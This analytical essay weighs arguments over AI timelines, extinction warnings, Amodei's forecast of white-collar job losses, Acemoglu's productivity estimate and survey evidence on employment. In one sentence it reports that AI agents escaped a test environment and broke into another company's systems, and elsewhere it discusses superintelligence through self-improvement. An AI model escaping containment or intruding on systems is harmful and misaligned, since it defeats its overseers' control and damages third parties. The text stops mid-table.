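Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. The magazine then printed a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, Mitchell's later opponent. Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. He had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that people who chose a later date were not worried. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he was plainly worried. Dafoe and Russell also noted that the same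 figures would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey showed. (FHI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, noted that Dafoe was also a research associate there, but this does not affect the argument.) Their own evidence of expert concern was weaker than it sounds. They cited a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure combines disappointing outcomes with catastrophic ones. Muehlhauser had reported an average of 8% for existential catastrophe alone from the same survey.

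They also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to be certain that something is far off, but it isn't evidence that AI is near. Simon's overoptimistic prediction about chess is an equally good reason not to be certain that something is near.

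Etzioni accepted more of the worry than his headline suggested. In Carmichael (2016), *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he called the risk "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. In his response to Dafoe and Russell, he apologised for quoting someone who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that the White House report on AI had eased his concern about how the media presented Bostrom's work. He disputed the urgency of the risk, while Dafoe and Russell defended its possibility and the need to begin work on it well in advance, which is a modest claim about urgency.

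### Whether an undated risk can guide action

The critics can accept Byrnes's point about the wording of the motion and still argue that he missed why the date matters. The extinction statement asked for the risk to be made a priority, and governments set priorities by comparing dangers. They know roughly how often pandemics occur and that nuclear weapons exist, but they can't judge how much to spend, or when, on a danger that might arrive in five years or five hundred.

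If LeCun is right that nobody has invented the design for human-level AI, safety research on today's models may be wasted, like research on propeller safety for people who will fly in jets. Mitchell argued at the debate that talk of extinction draws attention from harms such as misinformation and bias, and in her interview she worried that it could keep humanity from getting some of AI's benefits. A warning without a date is also hard to test, because each year that passes safely is compatible with it.

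Much of this is correct, but it doesn't follow that people must know the date before they act. They need to compare the years until dangerous AI arrives with the years needed to prepare for it. Waiting is safe only if it leaves enough time to prepare. When the arrival date is uncertain, the decision depends on the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the preparations are finished.

Suppose someone in 2023 thought dangerous AI would arrive between 2028 and 2128, with every year equally likely. Her median estimate would be 2078, 55 years away. If preparation starts at once and takes 30 years, it ends in 2053, and there is a 25% chance that the AI arrives first. If preparation takes only five years, she can finish by the earliest possible date. Muehlhauser and Etzioni could therefore have agreed about when dangerous AI might arrive and still disagreed about whether to start preparing.

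A reader of Byrnes's post similarly argued that the worried side has to show only about a 5% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, while anyone who says there is no need to worry has to show that the chance is almost zero. Another reader replied that by this reasoning any sufficiently horrible possibility could demand our attention. That objection would succeed if the 5% were invented, so the number needs some support, and in 2023 it had little. When von Wendt reported that Bengio put the probability of existential risk at 10% to 50%, Bengio replied that the figure was for superhuman AI and that he had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

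LeCun's point about turbojets is harder to answer, because it implies that the years of preparation cannot start until someone has the design. Supporters of early action often reply with climate change, which Bengio, Byrnes, Muehlhauser, and Dafoe and Russell all mention. The comparison shows that people plan for harms decades away. But each year's emissions make the later problem worse, so delay on climate is known to do harm, while delay in AI safety does harm only if useful work can be done before the machines exist. Some useful work probably can be done by then. Hendrycks wanted institutions set up in advance, and these don't depend much on how a machine works. LeCun said he had already thought a lot about how to design AI for safety, so he evidently did not think it was too early for that.

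People can test the warning without knowing when the machines will come, by looking for two developments that Muehlhauser said would weaken his case: the technical problems turning out to be easier, and effective international cooperation.

The critics have a stronger case against particular policies, such as a halt to the training of large models. Tegmark's case for a pause did depend on an early date. He told Griffiths that this was "very imminent stuff", and that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years or even one. It had not arrived by June 2025, which weakens the argument for having paused in 2023 but does not affect Muehlhauser's argument. Byrnes, though worried, told his readers that he was weakly against the proposed ban on large training runs.

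## The 2025 forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could go

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, was one of the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which gave no timeframe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an article of 28 May based on an interview with him, reports his forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest.

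The figures come from Axios's paraphrase of Amodei, who attached no probability to them. Carlini had put at least a 10% chance on US unemployment passing 10% within five years if society did nothing. Saying that an outcome "could" happen is consistent with giving it a 10% chance, so the two men may not have disagreed.

Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei was less guarded. He said of workers, "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen." People can be unaware only of something that is true, so the sentence presupposes that the job losses are coming.

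Amodei has kept to the warning since, but with changes of emphasis. In a television interview in November 2025, he said he expected AI to help junior staff at first and replace them later, but that the scale and timing were hard to predict (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*). He repeated the warning in an essay in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In May, Fortune's business editor, Lichtenberg (2026), wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was "changing the narrative".

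In a June policy essay, Amodei went further than the original forecast by writing that AI may well cause large and lasting job losses even if governments try to soften them, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (凤凰网, 2026). He thought such losses might be inherent in a technology that reproduces so much of human thinking. He proposed insurance against falling wages, tax breaks for firms that keep their staff, and a basic income if demand for human labour falls permanently. In September, when Amodei also called for slower AI development, Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gave four years as the period for that loss. This figure covers all white-collar jobs, not just entry-level ones, so it does not by itself show whether the forecast became milder or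 more severe.

### What the forecast assumes

Axios also described how Amodei and others expected the losses to happen. In outline:

1. Language models will soon match or beat people at the tasks that fill entry-level office jobs.
2. Business leaders will adopt the models in large numbers, "almost overnight".
3. They will use them to replace staff. They will stop creating new posts, then stop refilling old ones, and finally put AI in the place of existing workers.
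4. The people affected will not find other work quickly enough to keep unemployment below 10%.

The first step is about capability, the second is about adoption, and the last two are about replacement. Axios accepted that past technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed in the long run, but said AI might differ in its speed and in how many industries it affects.

The forecast's unemployment figure would require much larger job losses than its figure for entry-level jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts business and analytical jobs at about 20% of the US labour force. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of these jobs are entry-level. If half of that third disappeared and nobody affected found other work, unemployment would rise by a little over 3 percentage points, from about 4% to between 7% and 8%. A wider definition of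 white-collar work would raise the result. To reach 20%, AI would have to take a great many jobs above entry level or outside the office, and Axios did write of "tens of millions of jobs".

Under the removal test, which drops the assumption that AI will reach human level, the forecast about entry-level jobs can still hold. A bank that wants fewer trainee analysts needs a model that can summarise documents and draft financial reports, and that model doesn't also have to be able to run a laboratory. But the forecast does depend on models continuing to improve. If they had stopped improving at their May 2025 level, the forecast would only be a warning that some employers will manage with fewer juniors.

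This forecast depends on its date, unlike the extinction argument. If models good enough to replace junior staff arrive only in 2045, the forecast is false. In practice it also relies on present methods, because five years is very little time to discover a new principle, turn it into a product and sell it to most employers.

The June 2026 version requires more capable AI, because job losses will last only if machines are also better or cheaper than people at most of the new work that appears. This is the third step in the argument for the end of work. Amodei expects machines to meet this condition because he thinks the technology reproduces human thinking broadly, which is close to the assumption itself.

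### Which part the critics questioned

Axios gave the opposing view to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had written that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. This is an argument about the fourth step. It grants that machines take over old work and says that people end up better off anyway. (Altman is an odd choice of optimist. The economist Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, quotes him as saying in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop".)

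Garicano objects that there are no signs of a job apocalypse yet. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, likewise argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune called this a rebuttal in sharp tension with his employer's warnings. It is less of a rebuttal than Fortune suggested, because Amodei's forecast runs to 2030 and a person can believe both that the losses are coming and that they haven't started. By Amodei's account, other critics simply accused him of hype.

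None of these replies disputes what the models will be able to do. Others do, including LeCun, whose view that systems like ChatGPT are a dead end would, if correct, undermine both the first step of the jobs forecast and the extinction warnings. But a critic of the jobs forecast can attack several other steps, and an economist will naturally choose the ones about employers and wages. A critic of the extinction claim has fewer alternatives, because so much of that argument concerns what happens after very capable machines exist.

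### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effects. He calculated how much language models roughly like the existing ones would add to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He left human-level AI out of the calculation, but did not argue that it was far off.

His method comes down to a multiplication:

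productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

The first number, about 20%, comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. They had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in the O\*NET database, which Frey and Osborne had also used. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half at the same quality. A second category covers tasks that would need extra software built around the model to save that much time, and one common measure gives these half weight. Neither category measures whether workers would keep their jobs.

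The second number, 23%, is an estimate of how many automatable tasks firms could profitably automate within ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* notes that it comes from research on computer vision, so Acemoglu was assuming that language tasks would behave similarly. The third starts from studies that found an average saving of about 27% in labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, which brings the saving on total cost down to about 14%. So:

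0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0064

That is a gain of 0.64%, or 0.66% before rounding the inputs, spread over ten years. The first draft used a slightly higher labour share and gave "no more than a 0.71% increase", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu thought even this might be too high. He argued that the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. This doubt about capability is the closest he comes to challenging the assumption.

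The same inputs give a rough estimate of the effect on work. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and 23% of those are worth automating, so about 4.6% of all tasks would be affected. If the 27% saving in labour came entirely from using fewer hours, employers would need about 1.2% less work after a decade, so this calculation cannot produce job losses close to those Amodei forecast.

Human-level AI would change every input. High-level machine intelligence must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so it would set the first two inputs to 100%.

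| Input | Acemoglu's figure | With high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 100%, by definition |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 100%, by definition |
| Average saving on total cost | 14% | Depends on the price of the machines, but could be far higher |

If the machines halved total costs, the formula would give a gain of 50% instead of 0.7%. The 50% isn't a literal estimate, because the formula suits small changes to an economy whose tasks stay the same. But it shows that Acemoglu and Amodei could both be right about the question each was answering.

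Less drastic changes to the inputs also matter. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* puts exposure at 40% of labour income, almost twice Acemoglu's figure, and still ends with a modest gain: 1.5% in productivity and GDP by 2035, as Karger and colleagues report. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which draws on experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, arrives at about 20% over a decade. It keeps the 20% exposure, assumes that firms can profitably automate all of it, and projects that better models will raise productivity in those tasks by 175%:

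0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

The last factor is the labour share. The calculation uses a 175% rise in output per hour where Acemoglu's formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. That rise corresponds to a 64% cut in the time a task takes, which would give a gain of about 7%. This is still about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, and most of the difference comes from assuming that models will keep improving and that firms will find them worth using.

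*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different objection, which is that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but his formula leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. The omissions do matter. If AI speeds up scientific research, for example, the gain doesn't appear as a cheaper version of an existing task. But including such effects requires estimating how capable AI will become, which brings back the assumption Acemoglu had avoided. Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in economics later in 2024, told MIT that a gain of half a per cent in ten years was "better than zero", though disappointing beside the industry's promises.

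### Asking economists to suppose that the machines arrive

Acemoglu's estimate doesn't show whether Amodei's critics doubt AI's capabilities or its effects. Karger and colleagues designed a survey to separate these two doubts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran it with academic economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The main results come from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy research) and 38 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of prediction. Members of the public also took part. The survey took eight hours on average.

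Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI assists people. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced human a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal, clerical worker and customer service agent.

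An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The rapid scenario includes robots and prize-winning books, so it goes well beyond what Amodei's forecast about junior office staff requires.

Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, against 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. Superforecasters gave rapid progress just under 13%. Participants then forecast the economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each of the three in turn. The table shows the median forecasts for mid-century.

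| Group | Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation, 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. It matters here because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking, so it can stay low while jobs disappear.

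An ageing population accounts for some of the fall to 55%. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for the slow scenario (59.2%) and the rapid scenario (55%). The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people in an adult population of 270 million, which they rounded to 10 million lost jobs.

Ten million people leaving work is a large loss, but it would be spread over 25 years. If AI progress was rapid, economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030, far below the bottom of Amodei's range. This comparison is a little unfair to him, because capabilities that arrive in 2030 would not have had time to affect jobs by then. But the economists also forecast 6% for 2050, twenty years later, and the AI specialists forecast 8%. So most of these people did not expect Amodei's result, even when asked to assume more capable AI than his forecast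 requires. They disagreed with him about how employers and the economy would respond.

The medians leave out a great deal of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges of possible outcomes, about one in seven of the outcomes under rapid progress had participation below 45% in 2050, far below any rate in modern US statistics. Karger and colleagues warn governments against planning only for the median.

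They also split the total variance (the spread of possible outcomes) in the economists' forecasts by source. For growth in 2030, nearly 84% came from each forecaster's own uncertainty, another 16% from disagreement about the effects of the same level of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how much progress there would be. For participation in 2050, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for about 40% and 0.2%.

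This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". But his conclusion may still hold for the wider debate. Half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between roughly 7% and 20%, so the sample contained few people who think such machines are nearly certain by 2030, and Cunningham wanted to explain why those people disagree with economists. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the most extreme views, that two people can imagine different machines under the same label, and that the historical graphs shown in the survey may have pulled forecasts towards the past. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey.

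A separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities but made much the same economic forecasts. This is some evidence that experts can come to expect faster AI progress without changing their minds about jobs.

### Whether slow adoption would protect jobs

Economists in the survey most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that firms take decades to absorb a new technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually.

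"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, building products on it, and changing how people and organisations work. It argues that invention can be fast, but that the last stage can go only as fast as institutions change. Its main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged the factory floor around many small motors and retrained their workers.

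Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the usual evidence of capability. Doing well in a bar exam does not show that a model can practise law, because lawyers spend little of their time answering exam questions. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations and regulators will want to see a system work reliably before they let it make decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people's jobs to shift towards directing and checking AI.

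If they are right, Amodei's second step fails even if the first holds. For example, models could match junior staff in 2027, and most employers could still be reorganising in 2040.

One objection is that the motor is a poor comparison for a machine with human-level intelligence. Owners had to redesign their factories because a motor couldn't do what a steam engine and its operators did in the same place. An AI system that can do everything a junior employee does could read the same emails, use the same software and take the same instructions, so the firm would have little to redesign. New firms would have no old way of working to replace. On this view, adoption depends partly on capability, and it was slow in past cases because the machines could do only part of the job.

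I think this reply answers the claim that adoption must take decades whatever AI can do, but it answers Narayanan and Kapoor's practical point less well. Someone still has to be liable when the system gives a client bad advice, and a law or a licensing body won't change just because a model improved. The reply also assumes very capable AI, so an economist who doubts that such AI will arrive by 2030 has no reason to accept it.

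Evidence on adoption supports both sides, depending on what is measured. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly half of US workers had used AI. Yet generative AI assisted only about 3% of working hours in 2024, according to Karger and colleagues. The economists in their study expected that share to reach 10% by 2030, or 24% if progress was rapid. However, employers can cut junior hiring before they reorganise any work, so slow adoption protects current employees more than people looking for their first job.

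### Employment since ChatGPT

The US unemployment rate does not support Amodei's forecast so far. Garicano put it at 4.1%, half a point higher than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999. It would have to more than double to reach 10% by 2030.

The evidence for an effect on young workers is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

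Across all ages, they found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the more exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. There would have been 110 if their employment had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs, so the shortfall is about 19% (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

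The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, which fits the first thing Axios said employers would do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do, and found that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do the task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it more as a helper.

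Critics questioned the cause soon after the first version came out in August 2025. Economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Higher rates make firms cut back on hiring, and industries exposed to AI might have been more sensitive to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

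Other objections are harder to answer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that the gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. A poor market for graduates might therefore explain part of it, although AI could itself be the reason that market is poor. Some of the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs appeared before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the new version, they add that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they are set up. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

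Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, Karger and colleagues report, but it was not closely linked to which firms had adopted generative AI. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that AI is replacing these workers, since one would expect the firms that use it to hire fewer of them. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, cites other studies that found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the US and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so the start of any earlier decline needs another explanation.

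Even if AI caused the whole gap, it did so with models that nobody in the survey would have placed in the rapid scenario. This supports the result of the removal test, that young people can lose out without human-level AI. The gap is still much smaller than the half in Amodei's forecast. If it kept widening by four percentage points a year, it would reach about 35% by mid-2030. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not project this, and Amodei did not predict a steady trend. He expected employers to hold back and then move almost at once.

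## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the official response

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving Amodei's company, published a warning that has a deadline and depends on AI far more capable than today's. Amodei's jobs forecast also has a deadline, but it could come true without human-level AI. The extinction statement he signed in 2023 depends on very capable AI but has no deadline.

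Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Announcing his resignation on X, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He complained that their safety work was inadequate, and that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not accuse either company of faking its safety work.

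Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* noted that this was his personal estimate, not the company's. Samuel Marks, another current Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*.

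On 9 September the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be very foolish to put the risk at 1%, but he added that nobody really knows how to estimate it (NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). He also said he once expected such a catastrophe in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may come within ten. He did not explain the change, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

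Others had given similar warnings before, but far more people listened to these. Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini thinks one reason was that, over the summer, AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. This gave the public a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

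### What the warning needs

Coxon and Hubinger both said the danger does not come from existing models. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models cannot outsmart people well enough to cause it (IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Hubinger was worried about superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement (NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*). Coxon expected that process to begin soon, and thought the risk of extinction would begin with it (TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć"*).

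Their argument therefore runs roughly as follows:

1. Within a few years, AI systems will be good enough at AI research to improve themselves.
2. This will soon lead to superintelligence.
3. Nobody will know by then how to make a superintelligence safe.
4. So AI could kill everyone within ten years, or even by 2030.

If we don't accept the date in step 1, only the undated claim of 2023 remains, that AI might one day destroy humanity. Like Amodei's jobs forecast, the warning relies on present methods because its deadline is so near. Coxon argued for this only briefly, writing that everyone had seen the progress and that it "is not slowing".

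The level of intelligence these warnings assume is less simple. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay urging "extreme caution". He wrote that an AI could be dangerous if it outperformed people in enough fields, even if not in all of them (Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*). Carlsmith's extinction argument makes a similar allowance. But in Coxon's version, AI research has to be one of those fields because the later steps depend on it.

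Hubinger's figure shows how much the date matters. Since he thinks present models carry little risk, almost all of his 10% must come from superintelligence:

chance of extinction in ten years ≈ chance of superintelligence in ten years × chance that it then kills everyone

If he thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, he must put the second chance above 20%. Someone who gives it only a 5% chance of arriving by then cannot reach 10%, even if she is certain that it would kill everyone. Two people can therefore agree completely about how dangerous a superintelligence would be and still disagree about Hubinger's estimate. (His ten years also end well after Coxon's decade does. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, only about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030.)

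In his most quoted sentence, Coxon described what the builders of AI believe, which is easier to establish than whether they are right. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that this was true of them. Coxon told WIRED that the consensus among his colleagues was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity", and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

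### Objections to the date and the methods

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that they did not need to worry about extinction by 2030. But he valued Coxon's account of how people at the two companies think, and defended him against false stories about his career. In another post, quoted by Talking Points Memo, Marcus said he disagreed with Coxon "around timing" and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon.

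People who expect fast progress can reply that sceptics have often underestimated its pace. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) gives an example in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved that score in July 2025. Williams adds that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others had verified it.

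This record is a good reason to distrust anyone confident that AI will not soon do some particular thing. It supports Coxon's date less directly, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, while much of what a machine would need to overpower humanity cannot be checked that way. It is unclear whether forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics are also underestimating it elsewhere.

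Others objected to putting any number on extinction. Talking Points Memo compared the estimates to late-night talk in a student dormitory, because nobody has a framework for making them. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, a Chinese column about a Guardian interview, Hinton answered that he was not making a prediction and gives a number to convey that the risk is serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

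That is a fair defence of the warning, but it makes the number useless as evidence about the date. In the same interview Hinton put the risk at 10% to 20% over the next few decades, although a month earlier he had accepted about 10% for a single decade. The two figures are compatible if most of the risk comes early, but given his explanation, it is more likely that he meant both as "seriously worrying".

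*AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column in the Irish trade publication TechCentral.ie, criticised present AI methods. It argued that a language model has no mind and no picture of the world, so it cannot decide to wipe out humanity, although people might use AI to design terrible weapons. This argument concerns today's AI, which Coxon and Hubinger had already agreed could not cause extinction. To answer them, a critic would have to show that further training and refinement cannot remove these limits. It is also not obvious that an AI would need a mind to wipe out humanity. Hinton fears that an AI might get rid of people as a step towards whatever goal they had given it (Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

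### Objections to the speakers

Some critics focused more on why people believed Coxon. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had caused such alarm, and was dismayed that few journalists had asked what Coxon's opinion was worth. They assumed that the people who make a technology must understand it best. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". By his account, she thinks the media readily believe industry insiders, whether enthusiastic or afraid, and either ignore outside critics or treat them as token sceptics.

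The strength of this objection depends on the claim. Researchers at AI companies see models and results before anyone else, so their opinion on how fast models are improving deserves some weight. Pachocki, for instance, wrote that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that progress could lead into recursive self-improvement. But these researchers have no special knowledge of epidemics or power grids. Talking Points Memo, agreeing with Marcus, says that most of those who fear extinction know very little about the fields they imagine it coming from. Insiders therefore have more authority on how soon AI will advance than on whether it will cause extinction, which is awkward for critics who accept the danger and dispute only the timing.

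Insiders' evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents or specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower and told an interviewer that he was not revealing secrets, only saying in public what researchers discuss privately (Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*). That answers the complaint about documents, but it leaves the public with opinions and no data.

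Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, asked on the news site Zeteo whether people should trust an industry that wants them to believe they may have ten years left, and compared the story to the plot of a science fiction film. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026), the journalist Kat Tenbarge described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Supporters of rapid AI development were also suspicious. According to Hindustan Times, they saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that would favour the biggest companies.

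Coxon had written that this was "not a marketing stunt", and IBTimes Australia reported that he gave up substantial pay by leaving. His own motives therefore look good, but that does not show that his former employer's are. Anthropic's warnings do not seem to have hurt it with investors, who bought its shares eagerly when it went public in November (Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). But a company can profit from a true warning, so Anthropic's motive is a reason to want independent evidence, but is not evidence of when superintelligence will arrive.

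### Objections to the idea of superintelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea itself is confused. In a public exchange in October, he argued that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to machines and finally omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

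In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that his argument needs nothing so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will be more intelligent than people.

Alexander is right that a comparison can make sense without an exact scale. But his conclusion assumes that AI will keep improving until it surpasses human ability in the areas that matter, which is the assumption in dispute. Pinker's point about experiments is his stronger one, because a machine can't work out how an untested drug affects the body by thinking alone. If it has to wait for trials as human scientists do, it will advance more slowly than the warnings suggest. That is a reason to expect machines to surpass human ability later, but it doesn't show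 that they never will.

Ball makes a related complaint about artificial general intelligence. He finds that when he asks its supporters whether it would include empathy, they say no and keep only the abilities that someone can measure and sell. He calls the result scientifically meaningless as a description of human intelligence. Pachocki could accept nearly all of this. He wrote that the intelligence of these systems "is not directly comparable to human intelligence", but he thinks they could still be dangerous. A machine with an arbitrary collection of abilities may be a threat if those abilities include hacking and persuasion.

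Ball's practical worry still holds despite this reply. He lists harms that AI already causes or could cause without overpowering anyone, such as disinformation, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who writes that regulation built around "a future fantasy" would distract governments from existing technology. Whether it would depends on what the regulation requires, because independent inspectors could check a model for both kinds of harm.

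### Direction and speed

In an essay published on 22 November, Williams offers a way to sort these disagreements. He divides each belief in what he calls the superintelligence perspective into a claim about the direction AI is heading and a claim about speed and scale. He is sceptical of the claims about speed and scale.

| Subject | The superintelligence perspective | What a sceptic can say while accepting the direction |
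|---|---|---|
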